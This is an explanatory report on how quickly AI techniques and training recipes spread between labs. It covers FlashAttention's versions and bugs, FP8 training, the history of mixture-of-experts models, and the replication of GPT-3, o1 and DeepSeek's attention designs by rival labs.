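A quick check can miss errors that occur only with certain inputs. In December 2023, xFormers fixed a bug that produced wrong gradients when a model used multi-query attention and the sequence length was one more than a multiple of 64. Earlier that year, it fixed a bug that returned invalid numbers for sequences longer than 32,768 tokens. A lab therefore has to test the input sizes it will use.

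FlashAttention is exact apart from rounding, since computers round after each addition and FlashAttention adds the numbers in a different order than standard attention. Rounding matters more in less precise number formats. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) examines training failures with FlashAttention in such formats. A lab that switches to FlashAttention has good reason to keep watching its loss curve.

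PyTorch 2.0 also didn't bring FlashAttention to every user at once. Its FlashAttention code required an A100 or newer processor, 16-bit numbers and heads with at most 128 dimensions. The library used ordinary attention for models that didn't qualify for any of its fast programs.

### The parts were four years old

Milakov and Gimelshein introduced the running softmax used in FlashAttention at NVIDIA in May 2018, in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*. It reduced the memory accesses per score from four to three and made softmax up to 1.3 times as fast. They noted that merging softmax with the layer before it would save another trip to memory but would be harder. FlashAttention, which merges softmax with the matrix multiplications on both sides, came four years later, in 2022.

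Rabe and Staats, at Google, had used nearly the same formulas for attention in December 2021. They thought researchers had overlooked the trick. At 16,384 tokens, their method needed 59 times less extra memory than standard attention, but it was 13% slower, and 35% slower when it also computed gradients. They later suggested that Google's processors already had enough memory bandwidth for standard attention. Dao and colleagues wrote low-level code for NVIDIA's processors, where memory was the bottleneck, and got a large speedup.

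The recorded lag leaves out the years before FlashAttention because nobody had yet described the complete method. GPT-2 was public by February 2019, and FlashAttention later made it train 1.7 times as fast as the best existing code did, so a lab could have benefited from the method about three years before it existed. Reading papers faster would not alone have been enough to get the method sooner, since someone also had to work out how to combine the parts and write difficult code.

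### Rewrites for new chips

Dao and colleagues warned in 2022 that code written for one generation of processors might not work on another. These are the four versions, with the dates on which NVIDIA announced the chips:

| Version | Paper | Chip | Chip announced | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | A100 | May 2020 | 24 |
| FlashAttention-2 | July 2023 | A100 | May 2020 | 38 |
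| FlashAttention-3 | July 2024 | H100 | March 2022 | 28 |
| FlashAttention-4 | March 2026 | B200 | March 2024 | 24 |

The H100 and B200 reached customers some months after NVIDIA announced them, so the delays for the last two versions are shorter when measured from delivery. FlashAttention-2 was a better program for the same chip as the original, the A100. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reports that the original reached only 25 to 40% of the A100's maximum speed, while the new version reached 50 to 73%, mainly by dividing the work better among the processing units.

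The next two versions were written for new hardware. *FlashAttention-3* (2024) reports a further speedup of 1.5 to 2 times from using features of the H100. According to PyTorch, that code could not run on the B200 because NVIDIA had removed the matrix instructions it used.

The B200 also sped up matrix multiplication enough that the exponentials now take as long to compute. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, calculated the times for a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys with $d = 128$, which needs $4 \times 128^3$ operations for matrix multiplication and $128^2$ exponentials. Each processing unit of the B200 can do 8,192 matrix multiplication operations and 16 exponentials per clock cycle, so both parts take 1,024 cycles. On the H100, matrix multiplication took 2,048 cycles, which left plenty of time to compute the exponentials alongside it.

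FlashAttention-4 therefore computes 10 to 25% of the exponentials on other parts of the chip, using a polynomial approximation. The approximation is off by at most 0.009%, less than the 0.39% change that rounding the result to 16 bits can cause. FlashAttention-4 also skips the running softmax's rescaling step unless the maximum has risen a lot, and corrects for the skipped steps in the final division. It reached 71% of the B200's maximum speed.

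Labs with B200s could run fast attention before March 2026 because NVIDIA's own cuDNN library supported the chip early. FlashAttention-4 was at most 1.3 times as fast as the cuDNN version that Zadouri and colleagues tested. During the delay, labs missed only part of the speedup on attention, which is one component of the model.

Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, report an average speedup of 7.3% on FlashAttention-4's own tests, although one of the four types of calculation became 1.5% slower. NVIDIA's B300 computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, so the best program for one may not be the best for the other. Much of the remaining delay is programming time, which AI coding agents could shorten. FlashAttention-4 already saves human programmers time by compiling in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 for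 its predecessor.

### Approximate attention was earlier and less popular

By 2020, researchers had published many ways to make attention cheaper by approximating it. Linformer compresses the keys and values, and Reformer compares each token only with others that are likely to matter. For many of these methods, the arithmetic grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Dao and colleagues compared several of them on five tasks with inputs of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens:

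| Method | Exact? | Average accuracy | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | yes | 59.3 | 1.0× |
| FlashAttention | yes | 59.8 | 2.4× |
| Linear attention | no | 59.6 | 2.3× |
| Linformer | no | 54.9 | 2.5× |
| Performer | no | 58.9 | 1.8× |
| Reformer | no | 57.6 | 1.3× |

The half-point difference between the two exact methods shows how much the scores vary by chance. Linear attention nearly matched FlashAttention here, so lower quality can't be the only reason labs passed over the approximate methods. Those methods reduced arithmetic, but memory traffic was often the bottleneck. They also changed how models learn, and one of them, the Performer, improved little with size in Tay and colleagues' tests.

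In 2023, Dao wrote that most large training runs still used standard attention, as far as he knew. The case for approximate attention is stronger for very long texts. In Dao and colleagues' tests, some approximate methods became faster than FlashAttention at between 512 and 1,024 tokens, and their advantage grew with text length. Some open models have since adopted forms of attention that need less computation. Qwen3-Next, from 2025, uses a type of linear attention in most of its layers.

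### FP8 training changes the numbers

FP8 training runs faster on the same hardware because it stores many of the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. In the more precise of its two common formats, the only values from 1 to 1.25 are 1, 1.125 and 1.25, so 1.05 becomes 1. Rounding can change a number by up to about 6%, compared with 0.4% in the 16-bit format used for most training. The network's design stays the same, but these errors could alter what it learns.

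NVIDIA and two other chip companies proposed the FP8 formats in September 2022. Two months later, NVIDIA reported that its FP8 library made training 37% faster in the same BERT entry that gained 8% from the new attention program. Inflection AI announced in November 2023 that it had trained Inflection-2 partly in FP8. DeepSeek-V3 followed in December 2024, 27 months after the formats were proposed. Its developers first tested FP8 training on smaller models and compared the loss with that of 16-bit training.

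FP8 took longer than FlashAttention to reach publicly documented frontier models, even though its gain in NVIDIA's test was several times larger. The need for trial training runs probably explains part of the difference. Hardware also contributed, because FP8 needed the new H100, while FlashAttention ran on the A100s that labs already owned.

FlashAttention-3 has a 16-bit mode, which a lab can check against standard attention in minutes, and an FP8 mode. The FP8 mode has 2.6 times less numerical error than a standard FP8 method, but the paper leaves the mode's effect on large-scale training to future work. *FLAMIA* (November 2026) offers 4-bit attention for training on the B200 and B300.

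## Mixture-of-experts models: from 1991 to the standard design of 2025

A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by using only part of the network for each token. Researchers published the basic idea in 1991 and the version that labs now use in January 2017, but it became the standard design for large open models only in 2025. The leading labs knew of it for most of that time, but they needed much longer to make it train reliably and run efficiently across many chips.

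### How a router picks experts

In most layers of such a model, many small feed-forward networks, called experts, replace the single feed-forward block. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the best few process it. For a token's vector $x$, the layer computes

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in T} s_j}.$$

Here $E_i$ is an expert, $s_i$ is its score, and $T$ is the set of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. The gate weights $g_i$ add up to 1. If four experts score 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1 and $k$ is 2, the first and third process the token, with gate weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

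The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to count the model's parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, 58 of which contain experts. Each of those 58 has one shared expert that processes every token and 256 other experts, from which the router selects eight for each token. Each expert is a SwiGLU block with three 7,168 by 2,048 weight matrices, for a total of 44 million parameters per expert.

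| | Total parameters | Active for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in one layer | 257 × 44 million = 11.3 billion | 9 × 44 million = 0.4 billion |
| Experts in 58 layers | 656 billion | 23 billion |
| Attention and everything else | about 14 billion | about 14 billion |
| Whole model | 671 billion | 37 billion |

The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the number of active parameters influences how much arithmetic it does, as *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) explains. DeepSeek-V3 does roughly as much arithmetic as a 37-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

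### Load balancing

Without a correction, a router tends to send nearly all inputs to the same few experts. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues found in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) that this imbalance reinforces itself, because the favoured experts get more training and the router then scores them even higher. The imbalance also wastes hardware when the experts are on different chips, because the other chips have to wait for the busiest one.

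The usual remedy adds a penalty to the loss. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used

$$\alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. With four equally busy experts, the penalty is $\alpha$. If every token goes to one expert with near certainty, it is $4\alpha$. They also capped the number of tokens per expert. With 1,024 tokens, eight experts and a quarter of spare room, each expert takes at most 160, and any excess tokens skip the layer through the residual connection.

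A strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text, since it sends some tokens to experts that suit them less well. DeepSeek's earlier models had separate penalties for imbalance between experts, between devices and in communication, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on giving each expert a bias, a number the router adds to that expert's score when choosing which experts to use. After every training step, the bias falls by 0.001 for overloaded experts and rises by the same amount for underused ones.

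If the first expert's bias in the example above has reached −0.2 and the second's +0.2, the scores used to choose experts become 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, so the second expert replaces the first. The gate weights are still calculated from the chosen experts' original scores, 0.3 and 0.9, which give weights of 0.25 and 0.75. DeepSeek kept only a very small penalty, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. No token had to skip a layer.

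### From vowels to translation, 1991 to 2020

In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained separate networks to divide up a vowel-recognition task, so that each could handle its part with a very simple design. They aimed to split a problem into easier ones rather than to save computation. A standard gate of the period, from 1994, gave every expert some weight, so all of them had to run. Most later work treated the mixture as the whole model, but in 2013 Eigen and colleagues used mixtures as layers of a deeper network and suggested running only some of the experts.

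Shazeer and colleagues made that suggestion work at scale in 2017. They blamed earlier disappointments mostly on hardware and data. Graphics processors are much faster at arithmetic than at branching. The processors also need large batches, but splitting a batch among experts leaves each expert with a small one. If 1,024 tokens each go to 4 of 256 experts, the average expert gets only 16 tokens. Moving tokens between chips could also take longer than processing them. The image sets in earlier studies had at most 600,000 pictures, too few to justify billions of parameters.

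They solved this by pooling the batches from all the chips, which with 32 chips would raise the average from 16 tokens to 512, and by making each expert large enough for its arithmetic to outweigh the communication. On a benchmark of news text, one of their models had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 34.1, compared with 34.7 for the best earlier model after the same number of passes through the data. Their model needed only 6% as much arithmetic per word.

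These experts sat between LSTM layers, and the transformer appeared five months later. A Google software library added experts to transformers in 2018 but came with no language results. In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a translation transformer with over 600 billion parameters in four days on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. Much of their contribution was a software tool. Developers mark how to divide a few parts of the model, and the compiler automatically spreads the rest across the chips.

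### Runs that failed only at large scale

Fedus and colleagues simplified the design in January 2021 by sending each token to a single expert. The 2017 paper had conjectured that the router needed to send each token to at least two experts in order to learn. The new models trained up to seven times as fast as a dense T5 with the same computing resources, and a version with 1.6 trillion parameters trained four times as fast as the largest T5. Narang and colleagues retested the design at Google and also found a clear gain.

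Training was unstable, though. The router's softmax uses exponentials, which magnify rounding errors. In the 16-bit format that Google used, the only values from 128 to 256 are whole numbers, so rounding can change a score in that range by 0.5, which can change an expert's weight relative to another's by 65%. Training a model entirely in that format failed. Computing just the router in 32 bits fixed the problem with no measurable loss of speed. But this wasn't enough for Switch-XXL, a 395-billion-parameter version that did far more arithmetic per token, and the team stopped its training early.

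Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) explain in *ST-MoE* that training instability is hard to study because small models rarely become unstable and large ones cost too much to train repeatedly. They chose a model size at which two of six ordinary runs failed, then tested each remedy in three runs. Several remedies stopped the failures but made the model worse. The exception was the router z-loss, a penalty on large router scores, which stopped the failures and slightly improved quality.

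Three successes out of three is weak evidence, because if a remedy did nothing and a third of runs still failed, three in a row would succeed 30% of the time. The 269-billion-parameter model that Zoph and colleagues later trained is more convincing. It set records on a range of language tasks, including some on which sparse models had lagged, partly because they had been fine-tuned with settings that suited dense models.

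Two months later, Google announced PaLM, which was dense.

### GPT-4 and the open models

OpenAI has never confirmed the design of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, reported that it was sparse. According to leaked details in The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), it has 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts of about 111 billion each, two of which run at a time. Epoch AI puts the attention blocks at 55 billion parameters. Together, the experts and attention blocks total 1.83 trillion, so the figures are consistent, but they may all come from the same leak. NVIDIA mentioned a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters in its 2024 keynote, and Windows Report suggested that this might be GPT-4 in *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024).

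The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. It has eight experts per layer, two of which process each token (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026). Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gentic.news lists as a mixture-of-experts model, followed in February 2024. DeepSeek-V2 and then DeepSeek-V3 used many smaller experts, which allow more combinations.

In April 2025, Meta switched to a mixture-of-experts design with Llama 4 (*Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models*, 2025), and Alibaba used one for its larger Qwen3 models. Even the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 has 128 experts per layer (*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, 2026). In August, OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, which are also sparse.

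| Model | Public by | Total parameters | Active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (unconfirmed) | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | about 275 billion | 15% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

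According to Digital Applied (2026), every frontier model with open weights was a mixture of experts by April 2026. It reports only rumours about the closed models, and these exclude Claude. Digital Applied is also the source of the DeepSeek-V4-Pro figures. Druva, a software company, says that the newest models it examined use under 2% of their parameters for each token, and that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

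### Why Meta kept Llama 3 dense

Meta released the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in July 2024, after the mixture-of-experts models Mixtral, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says Meta chose a dense transformer over a mixture of experts "to maximize training stability". Meta's preliminary experiments with more complex architectures and training recipes had not shown benefits that outweighed the added complexity.

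Meta must have known of the technique well before Llama 3, since its own researchers had trained sparse language models in 2021. The Llama 3 paper also cites Shazeer and colleagues. It notes that Llama 3 outperformed Mixtral, but this is weak evidence against the mixture-of-experts design, because Llama 3 70B uses 70 billion parameters per token, Mixtral 8x22B uses 39 billion, and the two had different training data.

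Wasted computation alone doesn't seem to justify Meta's choice of a dense model. Suppose a sparse run needs a quarter of the compute of a dense one, in line with Fedus and colleagues' largest speedup, and a third of sparse runs fail completely, as in Zoph and colleagues' baseline. Including the failures, each successful sparse run would still take only about 38% of the dense run's compute on average. Meta may have doubted that the fourfold gain would hold in its own setup. A failed run also takes months, and the engineering would have taken still more time.

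DeepSeek-V3 appeared five months later. By the usual rule of thumb, it took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, less than a tenth of the 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> that Meta reports for Llama 3. In DeepSeek's own tests, it was still the strongest open base model. Better data and other techniques must account for some of the difference in compute. DeepSeek also reported no irrecoverable loss spikes and no rollbacks to an earlier checkpoint, so stable training was possible by then, at least for a lab that had already built two generations of mixture-of-experts models.

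Meta was not alone in choosing a dense design. At the end of 2024, when Llama 3.3 was current, Epoch AI named it and Mistral Large 2 as the best open models, and both were dense. Mistral had already released two sparse models before it chose a dense design for Mistral Large 2.

### Thirty-two years, six or two

| Counting from | To GPT-4, March 2023 (unconfirmed) | To Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | To Llama 4 and Qwen3, April 2025 |
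|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, 1991 | 32 years | 33 years | 34 years |
| Shazeer and colleagues, January 2017 | 74 months | 85 months | 99 months |
| Fedus and colleagues, January 2021 | 26 months | 37 months | 51 months |

The 2017 paper is the best starting point because it was the first to show large savings from running only a few experts per token, which is why labs use the design. Counting from 1991 would include decades when the technique had a different purpose. Counting from 2021 would make the lag too short, because the 2021 paper's main novelty was routing each token to a single expert, whereas Mixtral uses two and DeepSeek-V3 uses eight.

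Even counting from 2017, the lag depends on the end date. The 2017 paper's own models set records in language modelling and translation, so on the loosest definition the lag to first use is zero. For commercial general-purpose language models, it is about six years if GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model, as reported. If it wasn't, the lag is just under seven years to Mixtral, or just over seven to Gemini 1.5 Pro if Mixtral was too weak to count as a frontier system. The design took just over eight years to become mainstream among open models.

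### Where the eight years went

The first 41 months, up to GShard, went largely into developing hardware and software to spread a transformer's experts across many chips. The hardware for a modest version already existed, since Shazeer and colleagues had trained their news-text models on 16 to 32 ordinary graphics processors. Networking was still a problem in 2024, when exchanging tokens between machines on DeepSeek's cluster took about as long as the computation. Running the two one after the other would have roughly halved training speed.

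DeepSeek's engineers avoided most of that loss by designing a new schedule that overlaps computation with communication. They wrote their own low-level networking code, reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for it, and sent each token to at most four machines.

Unstable training was the most visible obstacle for the next 20 months, until the router z-loss was published as a remedy. Instability continued to deter Meta for more than two years after that. Each lab still had to verify the fix at its own scale.

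The cost of serving users first discouraged the use of mixture-of-experts models and later encouraged it. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's H100 chip must process about 300 tokens at once before its speed is limited by arithmetic rather than by reading weights from memory. A dense model needs only those 300 tokens, but each expert in DeepSeek-V3 receives on average one token in 32, so the model needs about 9,600. DeepSeek generates text on groups of at least 320 chips, which makes sense only for a service with very many simultaneous users. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) adds that routing produces irregular memory access, which software written for dense models handles poorly.

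Very large dense models are even harder to serve. Patel and Wong calculated that eight H100s couldn't run a dense trillion-parameter model at 33 tokens per second for one user. Even at one byte per parameter, the chips would have to read 33 terabytes per second, and together they can read only about 27. Sparse models read less, but the saving is smaller than the reduction in active parameters. Epoch AI estimates that, for fast replies to short texts, Mixtral 8x22B costs as much to run as a dense model with 90 billion parameters, although only 39 billion of its own are active.

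There is little evidence that knowledge of the technique spread slowly. Google's researchers published most of the main steps, and Shazeer worked on the papers of 2017, 2020, 2021 and 2022 as well as on PaLM. But researchers can know about a technique without giving it priority. Fedus and colleagues thought that the success of dense models had reduced the motivation to try sparse ones. They also listed complexity, training difficulties and communication overhead as obstacles.

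Most of these obstacles were integration problems, which were probably the main reason adoption was slow. A mixture of experts changes the network, the loss, the communication between chips, the fine-tuning settings and the system that serves users, and a weakness in any of them can cancel the gain. A residual connection, by contrast, takes one line of code, and it spread to speech and translation within nine months.

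Mixtral is the best counterexample, because Mistral was less than a year old when it released the model. But Mixtral's 47 billion parameters take up about 94 gigabytes in 16-bit form and fit on two large graphics processors, so running it requires no communication between machines. Larger models need more engineering work, and some of it has to be redone for new models. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek removed the limit on how many machines each token can be sent to, and had to redesign how it divides the model among chips to keep training efficient. It also replaced the dense blocks in the first few layers with mixture-of-experts layers in which a fixed rule chooses experts based on each token's identity. Other researchers had published this method in 2021.

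## How fast rival labs reproduced published training recipes, 2020 to 2026

A training recipe can spread faster than a single technique, even though it combines dozens of them, because rival labs already have recipes of their own and often need only the part responsible for the improvement. Mixture-of-experts models took about eight years to become the standard design, but DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in just over four months, although OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained the model.

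Rival labs have less to work out for themselves when the original developer reveals more. If the developer only announces a result, they learn just that it is possible. A paper may also outline the method. Labs with the full recipe, including the code, data and weights (the trained model's parameters), could repeat the run if they had enough chips.

| Original | What rivals could see | Reproduction | Time |
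|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | design and settings | OPT-175B | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | outline of the method | RoseTTAFold (less accurate) | 7 months |
| o1, September 2024 | the result and a few hints | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | method and weights, but no training code or data | ByteDance and Tsinghua University's version of one R1 experiment | 2 months |

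Labs did not always reproduce a model faster when its developer disclosed more. OpenAI revealed far more about GPT-3 than about o1, but an open copy of GPT-3 took more than five times as long to appear. The most likely reason is cost, since copying GPT-3 required a new pretraining run, whereas a lab could turn a model it already had into a reasoning model. DeepSeek later put the cost of that step for R1 at about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for training the underlying model.

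A small academic team built RoseTTAFold from an outline of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI, the team knew the general structure of AlphaFold 2's network but not its exact architecture, loss functions or training tricks. They trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 graphics processors. On proteins from the contest that AlphaFold 2 had won, RoseTTAFold's average score was 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

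### GPT-3: seven months to a better model, 23 to an open copy

Ben Cottier traced the spread of nine language models, including GPT-3, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). Seven of them fit his definition of a GPT-3-like model: a dense model that was trained to predict text, used at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations in training, and is at least comparable to GPT-3 in ability.

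DeepMind was the first to produce a better model than GPT-3. Its data sheet dates the model, Gopher, to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but DeepMind published nothing about it until December 2021. The lag between publications was therefore 19 months. Cottier estimates that the Gopher paper could have been ready nine months sooner, and the GPT-3 paper four months sooner. Both labs seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

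The seven months reflect more than copying, because DeepMind had started to scale up its language models before GPT-3 appeared. One of its researchers told Cottier that GPT-3 gave the work an organizational push. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up this work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful explicit replication of GPT-3, in May 2022. It was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 across 14 benchmarks, just good enough to count as a replica by Cottier's standard. Meta published the training code but gave the full model's weights only to researchers who applied for them.

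Most of the 23 months passed before Meta began the project. Cottier estimates that Meta took 78 days to produce a trained model, including 33 days of training, and that the paper came out four months later. Meta must therefore have started around October 2021, about 17 months after the GPT-3 paper.

Cottier names access to compute as the main obstacle for GPT-3's imitators, followed by the difficulty of finding people who could train models at that scale. Both became less of a problem while Meta waited:

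| Estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Costs fell partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. Better public software also made replication easier. Training text was never a serious obstacle, since Cottier estimates that collecting GPT-3's raw data cost only about $660,000. EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 but stopped at a model of 20 billion parameters because it lacked compute.

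But a lack of compute doesn't explain the delay at the richest companies well. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, and Cottier thinks they lacked only the insight that such models were useful and would improve predictably with size. Meta could also have afforded $49 million in 2020, so much of its delay may have been the time that insight took to spread.

Missing code and data caused shorter delays. Cottier estimates that the lack of public training code delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI by about two months. EleutherAI lost another four weeks because it lacked a large enough dataset and the code to process one, but it saved about a month by reusing GPT-3's published settings instead of searching for its own. These are rough guesses with wide ranges, but they suggest that a full recipe helps a small group far more than a large lab.

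### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more likely. It also showed that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. It did not disclose the algorithm or the data, and it hid the raw reasoning from users.

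DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, and Google released an experimental one in December. DeepSeek then released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and its speculative guess for o1 is ten times that.

Release dates probably overstate how long the technical work took. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, more than five months after o1. If the rumour is true, working out the basic method took less than 10% of that time.

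DeepSeek had a head start too. It had published R1's main training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in February 2024, seven months before o1. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and a program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, such as 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

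Suppose one of four answers is right. The rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so the right answer gets an advantage $A_i$ of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If two of the four are right, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a right answer gets a larger advantage when right answers are rarer. If all four are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

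Training adjusts the parameters to raise

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D.$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the model's current probability of writing answer $i$ divided by its probability when the answer was written. The clip function keeps this ratio within a narrow range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, making the right answer 50% more likely raises the objective no more than making it 20% more likely, so the objective doesn't favor large changes to the model based on four answers. $D$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for that movement.

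Before GRPO, labs usually used proximal policy optimization, which trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and leaves labs reproducing the recipe with one less component to get working.

Within days of R1's release, a group at Berkeley trained a three-billion-parameter model in a similar way on a number puzzle, and Hugging Face began an open project to rebuild the code and data that DeepSeek had not released. ByteDance and Tsinghua University repeated a DeepSeek experiment that applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek had reported 47% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American school students. Their first attempt, using plain GRPO, reached only 30%.

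By March 2025, ByteDance and Tsinghua had raised their score on the AIME 2024 math exam to 50%, using half as many training steps as DeepSeek. Among other changes, they discarded questions for which the model's answers were all right or all wrong, and loosened the upper limit on the probability ratio in the training formula. They suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details. Even a well-equipped team could not reproduce the result from the published formula alone, but this one found changes that worked in only about two months. They also released their code and data, so the next group could skip that work.

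### DeepSeek's attention design in other labs' models

DeepSeek also publishes its architectures, which makes it possible to follow single parts of its recipe into rivals' models. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) appeared with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. Instead of separate keys and values for every head, MLA stores one short vector $c$, compressed from the token's vector $h$:

$$c = W_D\,h, \qquad k = W_K\,c, \qquad v = W_V\,c$$

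The model doesn't have to rebuild the key $k$ to compute an attention score, because

$$q^\top (W_K\,c) = (W_K^\top q)^\top c.$$

It can multiply the query by $W_K^\top$ once and compare the result with each stored $c$. Rotary position embeddings would break this shortcut, because they put a rotation between $q$ and $W_K$ that differs for each pair of positions. DeepSeek therefore adds a small separate key for the position. In DeepSeek-V3, each layer stores 512 numbers per token for $c$ and 64 for the position key. Full keys and values for its 128 heads would take 32,768 numbers, 57 times as many.

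DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which DeepSeek released in an experimental model in September 2025, reduces computation on long texts. A small network called an indexer scores every earlier token, and the main attention uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores, or about one in 500 in a text of a million tokens. The dates in the next table come mainly from Raschka's gallery of model architectures.

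| Developer | First flagship with MLA | Lag (months) | First flagship with DSA | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 13 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | 19 | Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | 13 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5, February 2026 | 21 | GLM-5, February 2026 | 4 |
| Tencent | Hy4 preview, August 2026 | 28 | Hy4 preview, August 2026 | 11 |

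The lags for DSA are shorter, but the comparison is biased in its favor because DSA is only 14 months old and no lab can yet have taken longer than that.

Labs can also be expected to adopt DSA faster than MLA for a technical reason, which is that they can add it to a finished model. They train the indexer to imitate the existing attention and then continue training for a while. Raschka reports that Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro this way, by converting 24 attention layers of Kimi K3, which had come out 100 days earlier. MLA changes what every attention layer stores, so labs usually introduce it with a new pretraining run.

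Zhipu adopted multi-head latent attention (MLA), then 21 months old, and DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), then four months old, in the same model. Zhipu may have had little reason to switch to MLA until DeepSeek combined it with DSA. DSA doesn't require MLA, though, since a model from September 2026 combines DSA with grouped-query attention.

Some labs also improved the techniques they adopted. In GLM-5.2, from June 2026, Zhipu runs the indexer in one layer and reuses the selected tokens in the next three layers.

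Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) or a close variant on 36 of 138 model sheets. Thirty of those describe models from other developers, though several are refreshes of one design. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) appears on 14 sheets, from DeepSeek and seven other developers. Grouped-query attention and similar designs appear on 96, including those for Meta's and Amazon's largest open models of late 2026. DeepSeek's papers and weights are public, so Meta and Amazon presumably judged that the gain wasn't worth the change or preferred another way to save memory.

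### How far open models trail closed ones

The most common measure of how fast recipes spread is the gap between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were four months behind on average. For each day from January to late May, it took the open model with the highest score on its capabilities index and found the last date when the best available model was not significantly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must be higher than that of the best model available at the earlier date. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023.

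The newest figures, from 3 December 2026, are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a different index. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights were released on 4 November, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

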